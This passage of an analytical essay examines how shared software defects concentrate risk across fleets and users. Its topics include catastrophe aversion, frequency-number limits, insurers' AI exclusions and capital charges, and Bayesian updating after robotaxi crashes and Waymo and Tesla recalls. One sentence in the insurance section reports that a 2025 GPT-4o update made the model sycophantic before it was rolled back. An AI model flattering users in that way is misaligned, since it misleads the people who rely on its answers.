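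Suppose each employer wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants, and a qualified woman applies to ten of them. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion. If they all use the same program and it treats her application the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. Either way, such applicants average one wrongful rejection each, but with the shared program a tenth of them receive all the wrongful rejections and are turned down by all ten employers.

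Creel and Hellman argue that one employer's arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong the applicant. An employer who prefers purple shoelaces is foolish, but applicants have no general right to be judged by a sensible rule. The moral problem begins when the same rule shuts a person out of a large part of an important area of life. That exclusion needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't provide one. Even a rule that serves the employers' interests may not justify the exclusion if the harm is severe. Creel and Hellman also warn that breaking up a monopoly might not solve the problem, because competing systems trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

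The argument also applies to roads. Suppose one pedestrian in a thousand uses an unusual mobility aid that every car in a fleet recognises poorly, making her a hundred times as likely to be hit. The average risk to pedestrians rises by only about 10 percent, which could easily go unnoticed in crash statistics. But she faces the same error at every crossing, whereas if one human driver overlooks a pedestrian, the next will probably notice them.

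The best moral reason to be concerned about shared errors, even when they never cause a disaster, is that they make one person bear too much of the risk. This differs from catastrophe aversion because the complaint would be just as serious if the total number of deaths did not vary from year to year.

### Keeney's conflict

Fairness to individuals can conflict with avoiding catastrophes. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that anyone who evaluates risks by the number of deaths and prefers to spread risk equally must be risk prone, and so cannot also be catastrophe averse.

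Suppose two islands have 100 inhabitants each. On the first, one person will certainly die and the others are safe. On the second, each inhabitant has an independent 1 percent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one on each island. The second island distributes the risk equally, but it also has a 26 percent chance of two or more deaths, which is impossible on the first.

The general reason is that the variance of the number of deaths, for independent risks, is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all the people. Suppose a policy moves a small probability of death δ from a person with risk p₁ to a person with a lower risk p₂, without reversing which of them is in more danger. The average stays the same, but the variance increases by

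2δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ),

which is positive. So every step towards equality makes the total less predictable.

Keeney's result assumes that people's risks are independent, but a shared defect makes them dependent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, show that the conflict between making risks fairer and avoiding catastrophe persists if the dependence between risks doesn't change too much, but can disappear if it does. In their example, two people have independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, so both die with probability 1/8. A policy that gives each of them a risk of 3/8 and ensures that they never die together makes the risks both fairer and less catastrophic.

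For road fleets, the conflict between sharing risk equally and avoiding many deaths at once is real but small. Suppose an automated fleet is expected to kill ten people a year in a city of a million. If all the risk falls on 100,000 residents, each with an independent chance of one in 10,000, the variance in annual deaths is 9.999. If the whole city shares the risk equally, the variance is 9.9999. Fleet B's shared defect raises it from about 10 to about 9,900. A regulator can therefore try to protect both the pedestrian with the mobility aid and the public as a whole without worrying much about Keeney's theorem.

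### How a frequency limit encodes aversion

Some regulators express their attitude to large accidents through a limit on a frequency-number (FN) diagram, which shows how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. Let F(d) be the yearly frequency of accidents that kill d or more. The usual limit has the form

F(d) ≤ k/d^γ, or equivalently F(d) × d^γ ≤ k.

On a graph with logarithmic scales, this limit is a straight line that falls with slope γ. The constant k sets how strict the limit is overall, and γ sets how much rarer a large accident must be than a small one. According to Rheinberger and Treich, a slope above 1 implies catastrophe aversion.

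To apply this to the two fleets, we treat each of Fleet A's deaths as a separate accident and Fleet B's terrible year as one accident with 1,000 deaths. The table gives F(d) × d^γ for each fleet.

| Slope | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 |
| γ = 2 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 |

If k is 10, both fleets just meet the limit when the slope is 1. When the slope is 2, Fleet A still passes, but Fleet B exceeds the limit by a factor of 1,000. To comply, Fleet B would have to reduce the frequency of its terrible year from once in 100 years to once in 100,000. A change in slope that looks modest on the graph therefore greatly changes what the regulator requires. The resulting margin for ordinary errors has to be calculated separately.

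FN limits also let a company add many small accidents without penalty as long as the system's curve stays below the limit, because the system passes or fails only on the point where its curve comes closest to the limit or exceeds it by the most. Rheinberger and Treich object that such criteria have little theoretical basis.

### What people choose when asked

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission claimed in 1975 that the public accepts many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones. Most later evidence suggests the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen found catastrophe acceptance, three found catastrophe aversion and three were mixed.

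In one of these studies, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. Only 20 percent thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70 percent chose to reduce the accidents that kill one person.

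The main early evidence for aversion came from Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in a reply to Keeney also called *Equity and Public Risk*. They asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1 percent risk of death for every member of the group. Of the 118, 100 chose the certain death, the less catastrophic option. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the shared risk instead.

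Answers also change with the wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, one programme has a certain result and the other is a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. When the question described how many people would be saved, 72 percent preferred the certain result, but 78 percent preferred the gamble when it described how many would die. Druckman gave people both descriptions at once, and 43 percent chose the certain result.

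Officials may view losses that come together differently from the public. A study of 22 senior French administrators found strong aversion to such losses, although their responsibility for local safety may have influenced their answers. In a Swedish study of traffic safety, members of the public preferred preventing frequent accidents with one death each to preventing rare accidents with many deaths, while administrators were divided, with roughly 40 percent on each side and 20 percent indifferent.

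All of these choices were hypothetical, and few people have any practice in deciding who should live or die. The results also may not apply directly to robotaxis. Rheinberger found acceptance of losses that come together in questions about road accidents, while another team found aversion in questions about nuclear accidents, which people dread more and control less. A passenger in a driverless car is on a road but has no control, so it isn't clear which result is more relevant.

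Rheinberger's participants also explained that the authorities should be accountable for repeated small accidents, whereas they saw rare large ones as random acts. This reasoning applies poorly to a shared defect. If one faulty update killed 1,000 people, the public would probably not regard the deaths as bad luck, because a company would have written the update and decided to release it.

### Do scattered triggers count?

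Most of the software defects in Waymo's recalls caused failures one at a time. Whether such defects produce concentrated losses at all depends on what has to come together. Linnerooth-Buyer's paper offers a useful comparison of three risks to a group of 1,000 people, each with an expected toll of one death:

- Under Risk A, each person has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying.
- Under Risk B, there is a 1 in 10 chance that everyone faces a 1 in 100 risk of death, and otherwise nobody is in danger.
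- Under Risk C, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies.

Risk B has the same structure as Fleet B, a shared defect with scattered triggers. The probability of five or more deaths is about 10 percent under Risk B, compared with 0.4 percent under Risk A, but those deaths need not happen on the same day or in the same place.

Linnerooth-Buyer uses the three risks to separate an aversion to large numbers of deaths from an aversion to a shared fate, in which one chance event decides what happens to the whole group. She suggests that the second may be easier to defend morally, because it doesn't make the value of a life depend on how many others are lost with it. Some people prefer to take their own chances rather than share the group's. But this preference is a weak basis for treating robotaxis more strictly than human drivers, since a pedestrian has no more control over a drunk driver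 than over a defective program.

Risk B is more catastrophic than Risk A by Rheinberger and Treich's definition, which counts deaths regardless of when or where they occur. But most of the practical reasons for aversion don't apply to scattered crashes, because they don't overwhelm hospitals or block a city's streets, and they leave time to disable the software before all the deaths have occurred. The remaining reasons are that one failure is evidence about every other copy, and that it is unfair to the people whom the fleet repeatedly gets wrong. Premise 4 is considerably more persuasive for a faulty update or a failed service that affects many cars in the same city at once.

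To apply an FN limit, a regulator has to decide what counts as one accident. If the regulator counts each crash separately, the 28 confirmed American deaths from Takata's airbags barely appear in the part of an FN diagram that covers large accidents. If it counts by cause, they are a single accident with 28 deaths, and a limit with a slope of 2 would give that accident 784 times the weight of one that killed one person.

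## How insurers treat losses that come together

An insurer can go bankrupt in a single bad year, so it has a financial reason to avoid concentrated losses, regardless of how it values lives. To survive such a year, it holds capital, which is money beyond what it needs for expected claims. Investors want a return on that capital, and policyholders pay for it through their premiums. Premiums and policy terms can therefore show the financial cost of correlated losses.

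### Pooling and capital

Suppose each policy has a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim each year, so expected claims are $10,000 per policy. The insurer wants to be able to pay every claim in at least 199 years out of 200. If it sells only one policy, it needs the full $1 million, because the 1 percent chance of a claim is higher than the 1-in-200 chance of falling short that it accepts. The premium covers $10,000 of this, and the other $990,000 is capital.

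With 100 independent policies, the insurer expects one claim a year, and more than four less than once every 200 years. It therefore needs $4 million to cover four claims. Of that, $3 million is capital, which is $30,000 per policy. With 10,000 policies, it expects 100 claims a year and has to prepare for about 127, which takes only $2,700 of capital per policy.

Now suppose all the claims share a cause, so that there is a 1 percent chance that every policyholder makes a claim in the same year, and otherwise nobody does. In that case, selling more policies no longer helps the insurer.

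| Policies | Capital per policy, independent claims | Capital per policy, one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| 100 | $30,000 | $990,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,700 | $990,000 |

If investors want 8 percent a year on their capital, the premium before expenses in a pool of 10,000 policies is about $10,200 when claims are independent and $89,200 when they share a cause. Expected claims are the same in both pools, so the whole difference is the cost of capital.

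Insurers can pass some of their risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. A reinsurer can cover both Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes because they rarely strike together. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that spreading risk this way stops working when thousands of unrelated companies use the same AI model, because one defect could produce claims from all of them.

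### The AI exclusions

On 23 November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could be enough to void the cover. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

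Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of related claims. The Financial Times reported his remark that month, and the summary here follows The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. CSIS quotes him calling the second case "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

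The difficulty with losses that come together is that nobody knows how large the total could be. Ten thousand claims of $40,000 each add up to $400 million, but if each of the 10,000 companies had a policy with a $25 million limit, insurers could owe up to $250 billion.

The exclusions spread in 2026. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect on 1 January. In April, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among those that asked, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions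 in 2026. These counts of filings and approvals don't show how many companies have lost cover.

Other insurers have started to sell explicit AI cover. CFC added it to seven product lines in June 2026, and specialist policies now have limits of $25 million to $50 million. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, describes extensions to existing policies that cover AI losses up to a sublimit, a smaller cap within the policy's overall limit. Some insurers are experimenting with policies that pay a preset amount when a specified AI failure occurs.

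Correlation is only one reason for the retreat. The law firm Fenwick also lists the opacity of AI systems and the difficulty of modelling losses, alongside the potential for systemic harm. CSIS adds a rapid rise in lawsuits and a lack of data on ordinary losses. False content from AI systems has cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars and led to a $110 million defamation claim against Google. An insurer would struggle to price such a risk even if every claim were independent.

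Bodily injury and damage to tangible property from AI defects, which are among the risks most relevant to physical machines, remain insurable under product liability and general liability policies, at least for now. An insurer that thought correlation alone made a risk uninsurable would have no obvious reason to keep covering them, since a defect that injures people can also be in every copy of a system.

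### Three papers on shared models

Three papers from 2026 examine what happens to insurers and banks when many companies depend on the same AI models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues) compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people coded each combination from public materials, counting a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it. The study found no product that covers the combined losses when one model's failure produces claims at many insurers.

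They argue that reliance on a few model providers breaks two conditions for insurance. Losses stop being independent, and a premium high enough to cover the worst case would exceed what any customer would pay. They also explain why the usual methods for insuring against natural disasters fit poorly. An insurer can write a contract around a hurricane's name, date and wind speed, but there is no agreed scale for how badly a language model has deteriorated.

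Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), are more optimistic. They list six sources of accumulation, the insurers' term for one cause producing losses across many policies:

- A court ruling or new law that expands liability for everyone at once.
- Dependence on three cloud companies for about 60 percent of computing services.
- A fault in a widely used application or tool.
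- A fault at one of the three model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that have more than 80 percent of the market.
- A weakness common to nearly all AI agents, such as a flaw in a protocol they all use.
- Unexpected behaviour when many agents interact.

The first of these would affect companies even if they all used different software. Running different models would help with the fourth but not much with the second.

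Trout and colleagues also give reasons why a provider's fault might do less damage than its market share suggests. Each provider has several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Developers also patch defects quickly and rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden defect has less time to cause losses than asbestos did.

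This last argument is convincing for defects with scattered triggers, but much less so for a failure that occurs everywhere at once. Each patch can also introduce a new defect. In one of the paper's own examples, frequent updates both caused a problem and kept it short. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, found that it had become sycophantic, and reversed the change within a week.

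Nagaraj and Lee reach the strictest conclusion. Their expected-shortfall formula has a floor that doesn't fall as the fleet grows. They argue that a bank running a thousand agents on one base model should therefore get no diversification credit (a reduction in assumed risk) for losses the shared model causes. They conclude that monitoring can't remove this floor and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. They also distinguish accidents from attacks. A bad update is equally likely however many agents use the model, but an attacker gains more by targeting a popular one, so the probability of a shock may rise with the fleet's size.

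The evidence for these claims varies considerably:

| Claim | Paper | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Three providers have over 80% of the market | Trout and colleagues | Market estimate they cite |
| No product covers one model's failure across many insurers | Leung and colleagues | Review of public materials |
| A sufficient premium would be unaffordable | Leung and colleagues | Argument, without prices |
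| Most developers have a backup provider | Trout and colleagues | Assertion, without a figure |
| Rapid patching reduces hidden accumulation | Trout and colleagues | Argument |
| Losses per agent have a floor in any size of fleet | Nagaraj and Lee | Proof that assumes a common shock |

None of the papers measures how strongly losses from a shared model are correlated. Leung and colleagues write that every customer of a failed model would face the conditions for a claim at the same time, but Trout and colleagues point out that two systems on the same model can fail in very different ways, depending on their safeguards and use. The strength of the correlation greatly affects how much capital an insurer needs. In the example of 10,000 policies with a shared cause, the insurer would need $99,000 of capital per policy instead of $990,000 if only a tenth of the policyholders had a claim when the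 model failed.

The papers' agreement that correlation is a serious problem is weaker evidence than it looks. Leung and colleagues build their argument on a remark by Kalinich, who co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. That paper's lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, though its many other contributors include academics and people from AI companies. The paper describes accumulation risk as currently low or manageable through exclusions, but likely to grow quickly.

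### A higher price, a cap or fewer errors

Correlation adds a capital charge, but it doesn't follow that machines should make fewer errors on average. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies that each carry both earlier risks, a 1 percent chance of an independent $1 million claim and a 1 percent chance of a shared event in which every policyholder claims $1 million. The insurer still wants to be able to pay in 199 years out of 200, and investors still want 8 percent. Before any change, a year with the shared event costs the insurer about $1,010,000 per policy.

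| Per policy | Expected claims | Capital | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $20,000 | $990,000 | $99,200 |
| Independent claims fall tenfold | $11,000 | $990,000 | $90,200 |
| Cover for the shared event capped at $100,000 | $11,000 | $99,000 | $18,900 |

Cutting independent errors by a factor of ten lowers the premium by only about 9 percent, because the insurer still needs capital to cover the shared event. The cap lowers the premium by about 80 percent. An insurer worried about correlated losses will therefore look first at caps and exclusions, as insurers have done with AI.

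Trout and colleagues propose a rough pricing formula that obscures the difference between ordinary errors and shared failures. It multiplies the expected loss by a loading for accumulation risk. If the loading stays the same, a tenfold fall in ordinary errors also cuts the charge for shared failures tenfold. Adding a separate charge for shared failures to the expected loss would be more accurate.

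Making the shared event rarer may reduce the capital charge a lot or very little, depending on the solvency rule. If the event's probability falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, an insurer that holds capital for all but the worst year in 200 no longer has to cover it. Nearly all the capital requirement disappears, although the event would still bankrupt the insurer. If the insurer chooses to hold enough to pay for the event anyway, the capital hardly changes and the premium is still about $91,000.

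A cap on cover also doesn't prevent any harm. The policyholder has to pay for any shared loss above the cap, and if they can't, the victims go uncompensated for that part. A regulator who cares about the victims therefore can't simply copy the insurers' solution.

A higher price for depending on one model at least gives a company a reason to arrange a backup, improve its testing, or use people instead. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, similarly argues that insurers should demand better risk management instead of excluding AI. Such incentives are the best way for insurance to reduce errors, but they let each company find the cheapest improvement and don't require error rates to be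 a particular margin below the human benchmark.

The size of the charge also depends on who bears the loss. Governments can borrow to pay for a disaster that would bankrupt an insurer, and they have repeatedly taken on part of such risks. The United States did so for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and Britain helped set up a reinsurance pool for terrorism in 1993. Insurers' fear of concentrated losses partly reflects how much money they have, so it gives only limited support to premise 4.

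### Insurance for automated cars

A robotaxi company that owns its fleet can be a single policyholder. If a shared defect causes 1,000 crashes, all the claims go to that company, and its insurer can cap the total in one contract. Such a loss is closer to Kalinich's bearable single loss than to losses on 10,000 separate policies. Owners of cars with driver assistance, by contrast, buy insurance individually and from many insurers.

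Lemonade, a US insurer, gives customers a discount for miles driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving because of "far fewer accidents", according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road*. The discount reflects the cars' average accident rate, even though they all rely on closely related software. This is only one insurer's pricing, and its claims would not show a defect it has not yet paid for.

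The same article directs actuaries to a 2018 report that advised them to consider much less frequent crashes, more expensive claims, and a shift from drivers' own insurance to manufacturers' product liability. That shift would concentrate losses further. Today, claims from 1,000 drivers who make the same mistake are spread across many motor insurers, but claims from 1,000 crashes caused by one program could all fall on the manufacturer and its insurers. The 2018 report also raised the question of whether insurers would know which cars were running current software. Without that information, an insurer can't tell how many of its policies share a defect.

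## How one failure and one repair bear on every copy

Cars in a fleet share their software, so a crash in one is evidence about all of them. But engineers can also send a correction written for one car to the whole fleet. This is the strongest objection to the argument for a stricter standard, because a fleet that corrects each defect everywhere at once may end up making fewer errors than drivers who each learn separately.

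### Updating on a single crash

Suppose a company launches a new design, and a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the design is bad. Over the first few months, a good design would have 0.1 crashes on average and a bad one would have 2. The fleet then has exactly one crash. If crashes are independent for a given design, the Poisson distribution puts the probability of that result at 0.1e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.090 for a good design and 2e^(−2) ≈ 0.271 for a bad one. By Bayes' rule,

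P(bad | one crash) = (0.1 × 0.271) / (0.1 × 0.271 + 0.9 × 0.090) ≈ 0.25.

The regulator should now think there is about a 25 percent chance that the design is bad. That may seem low, since a bad design crashes twenty times as often as a good one. But there was a 59 percent chance that a bad design would have had at least two crashes by then, so a single crash also counts slightly in the design's favour. A second crash makes a much bigger difference:

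| Crashes so far | Probability that the design is bad | Expected crashes in the next equal period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 87% | 1.75 |
| 3 | 99% | 1.99 |

An early crash is also stronger evidence of a bad design than a late one. After a tenth of the distance, the expected number of crashes is 0.01 for a good design and 0.2 for a bad one. If the fleet has its first crash at that point, the probability that the design is bad is about 65 percent.

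Suppose that 10 percent of the drivers in a town are dangerous, and that over some years a safe driver averages 0.1 crashes and a dangerous one averages 2. If a woman has one crash in that time, the probability that she is dangerous also rises to 25 percent. The estimate for her neighbours stays at 10 percent, whereas in the fleet the new estimate applies to every car, including those that have never crashed.

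NHTSA reasoned in a similar way in October 2025, when it opened an investigation over one Waymo car that had driven around a stopped school bus. Because Waymo's system was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA concluded that there had probably been other incidents like it. By 5 December, Austin's school district had counted 20 that school year and Atlanta's had counted six, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus*. Some of these happened after the investigation began.

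### Generalising to other machines

People also generalise between machines that may have nothing in common. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants. In a typical one, participants read about a government that had miscalculated people's benefits. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistakes, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make similar mistakes for a different state, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

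| Experiment | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Nationally representative US sample | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| People who work or trained in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Participants told how often such calculations are wrong | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Participants told that the states' algorithms have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The difference in the last row is not statistically significant, whereas participants in the same experiment who read nothing about how the algorithms differed gave ratings of 5.28 and 4.39. Participants thought that algorithms were more alike than people are, and this belief seems to explain most of the effect, accounting for about 70 percent of the gap in a statistical analysis. Their scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no difference.

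Human oversight also removed the effect. The average rating was 4.30 when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision, 5.39 when an algorithm decided alone, and 4.60 for a person.

These judgments could have practical consequences. Parents and expectant parents who read about an algorithm's failure said they would be less likely to apply for family benefits if their own state used an algorithm to calculate them. The same report about a person's failure discouraged them less.

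It is harder to say whether the participants overreacted. Everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so the ratings don't show how much it changed anyone's mind. Participants also usually knew nothing about the second algorithm, and two states could have bought the same one. Longoni and colleagues think this is unlikely, because agencies hire different contractors or build their own systems. But most participants apparently stopped generalising once they learned that the algorithms were different, which is sensible, so their mistake, if they made one, was to assume that the algorithms were alike.

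The right amount of generalisation depends on how alike the designs are. Suppose two companies' designs each have a 10 percent chance of being bad, and the correlation between them is c. A crash that raises the first company's probability to 25 percent should raise the second's to

0.10 + 0.15c.

If both companies run the same software, c is 1 and the second probability is also 25 percent. If the designs are unrelated, it stays at 10 percent. If they share a few suppliers and some training data, c might be 0.2, which gives 13 percent. After the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new licences for Baidu's competitors. Evidence from Baidu's cars justified that decision only to the extent that the competitors' cars shared the relevant weakness, such as a rule to stop wherever they lose their connection.

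One car's failure does not always mean that the rest of its fleet is likely to fail the same way. A crash caused by one car's worn brakes is only weak evidence about the others. Even if the cause is in the software, other copies must meet similar conditions to make the same error, so an error on black ice has little bearing on the risk in Phoenix.

People can also generalise too far from one task to another. In experiments described in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people assumed that AI systems find the same tasks difficult as humans do, so they concluded too much from failures on tasks that are easy for people. If a robotaxi fails at one such task, like stopping for a school bus, other copies will probably fail in the same situation, but that doesn't mean the fleet is also bad at merging onto a freeway.

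### One repair for the whole fleet

A simple formula shows how much a shared repair can achieve. If a defect has scattered triggers, the expected number of incidents it causes is

k + rNT.

Here k is the number of incidents before the company recognises the defect, r is the rate at which each vehicle meets the trigger, N is the number of vehicles, and T is the time from recognition until every vehicle has the repair. Suppose each vehicle meets the trigger once in 100,000 days, and the company recognises the defect after three incidents and then takes 20 days to repair every vehicle.

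| Vehicles | Average time to the third incident | Incidents during the repair | Total | Total per 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 75 days | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 200 | 203 | 2.0 |

If nobody repaired the defect, it would cause about 15 incidents a year in the smaller fleet and 3,650 in the larger one. Human drivers are closer to that situation, because each must correct a bad habit individually. A larger fleet also has fewer incidents per vehicle, since the three early ones are spread over more vehicles. The objection is therefore serious, and it gets stronger as fleets grow.

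But the total number of incidents also grows with the fleet. With more than 15,000 vehicles, most incidents happen after the company knows about the defect. A company with a million vehicles would have ten a day while its engineers were writing and testing the fix.

The formula also creates a problem for premise 5, because r and T have the same effect on the total. Making the trigger ten times rarer would lower the larger fleet's total from 203 to 23, and so would completing the repair in 2 days instead of 20. A regulator who wants fewer incidents from shared defects could therefore demand faster repairs and leave the tolerated error rate alone. A rarer trigger also takes longer to notice in a small fleet. Among 4,000 vehicles, the third incident would come after about 750 days instead of 75, and every vehicle would have the defect throughout.

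Waymo's school-bus recall gives rough real values. The company knows of 13 incidents from that defect over about 54 days in the autumn of 2025. Across 3,067 vehicles, that is about one per 13,000 vehicle-days, or eight times the rate in the example. Waymo told NHTSA in its recall report that engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing an increase in such events. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and the last car received it 18 days later. At the same rate, a fleet of a million would have had about 1,400 more incidents in those 18 days. This estimate is crude because Waymo may not know of every incident and some of its cars rarely meet a school bus.

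A company can reduce k by acting on the first failure, but this causes more false alarms. In the earlier example, the design is still good in three cases out of four after one crash, but in only about one out of eight after two. Waiting for a second crash is reasonable if the first one dented a gate, but hard to defend if it killed someone.

### Whether the repairs worked

The formula holds only if the repair works. Companies can usually show that every car has received an update, but Digital Trends points out in a 2026 account of investigations into Tesla that this only proves delivery. If a repair prevents 90 percent of the failures, the fleet of a million still has one failure a day, or 365 a year, which is more than the 203 the formula gives for the defect as a whole.

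It can also take a long time to find out whether a repair worked. Before the repair, the fleet of 4,000 has one incident every 25 days on average, so a repair that did nothing would still have a 9 percent chance of being followed by 60 days without an incident. At its rate before the repair, the larger fleet would have about 600 incidents in that time, so its engineers would know within a day or two that the repair hadn't worked.

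The largest test so far followed Tesla's recall of about two million cars over Autopilot's weak controls against driver misuse. In April 2024, four months later, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy is adequate. The opening document, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists 20 crashes. The agency was concerned about crashes after the remedy and the results of its own preliminary tests on updated cars.

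Part of Tesla's remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it, so a completed update did not protect every car equally. The drivers most likely to look away may also be the most annoyed by the extra checks. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems but weren't part of the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why. These updates make it harder to tell how much the official remedy achieved.

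NHTSA has similar doubts about a correction to Tesla's Full Self-Driving. In March 2026 it upgraded its investigation of crashes in poor visibility, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Digital Trends, the agency is concerned that the system, both before and after an update, may fail to detect conditions such as glare and dust or to warn drivers adequately.

A more recent crash is weaker evidence. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was active, and the 2023 recall concerned Autopilot, a different product.

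### School buses after the update

NHTSA opened a recall query into Waymo's school-bus remedy on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the incident total is confidential and that a query is not a finding that the remedy failed.

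The update may have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. The release that Waymo blames for the defect had been in broad use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, and nearly a year passed between then and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the following 50 weeks, most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.5. To judge the remedy, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

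The early local reports are also hard to interpret. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district counted at least five violations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. A district spokesperson told CBS News only that a 20th citation had followed the announced fix. The two accounts may count from different dates. Waymo took 12 days to install the update, so some of the cars in the larger count may not have had it yet.

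The same behaviour can also have several causes. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports six incidents going back to May 2025, about three months before the software release that Waymo blames. If any of them happened before that release, a different defect must have caused it, and fixing the later one might not have helped.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other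 vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

In the recalled defect, a car drove on because its software had concluded that the car was blocking the bus. The update could have fixed this completely and still not prevented the January incident. The wrong answer in that incident is mainly evidence about one assistant, or perhaps about the video and instructions that assistants receive. But if every Waymo car would accept a mistaken "No" in front of an extended stop arm, the cars share another defect, which would need a different repair.

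Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. If the record is complete, the behaviour may have become much rarer, but the improvement came months after the recall remedy and may be due to later changes. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because a car receives one only if somebody records and reports the violation, and because few school buses are on the road in summer.

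### Freeways after two corrections

Waymo made changes after the freeway construction-zone events in Phoenix in April 2026, but seven of its cars made a similar mistake in the San Francisco Bay Area a month later. The company then recalled the software and installed a new version in June.

The problem continued, and the closed-lane recall of November 2026 covers 11 more events, all from the seven weeks before Waymo filed it. When California's regulator barred Waymo from the state's freeways, it cited three robotaxis that had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the United States. The company was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall, The Straits Times reported.

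Each correction may still have worked in the situation that prompted it. The Phoenix cars drove past signs at a closed ramp, while the Bay Area cars drove between cones from an open lane into a closed one. Waymo describes the circumstances behind the November recall as unusual. But if engineers correct one situation at a time, the number of repairs depends on how many such situations exist, which nobody knows in advance.

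The temporary restrictions were more dependable than the repairs, because a car that stays off freeways can't drive into a closed freeway lane. They can also be applied quickly. In the flooded-road recall, they reached all affected cars by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. T in the formula can therefore end when a company restricts its cars, even if the repair takes months. Passengers lose the restricted trips until the repair is done, and some will travel with human drivers instead.

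These cases probably make repairs look worse than they are on average, because investigators and journalists pay more attention to remedies that seem to fail. Waymo's towed-vehicle and gate recalls have not led to comparable public disputes. Still, the cases weaken the objection to a stricter standard. An update can reach every copy within days, but engineers may need several attempts to find all the causes of a behaviour, and any cause they miss remains in every copy.

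### When the repair is the next defect

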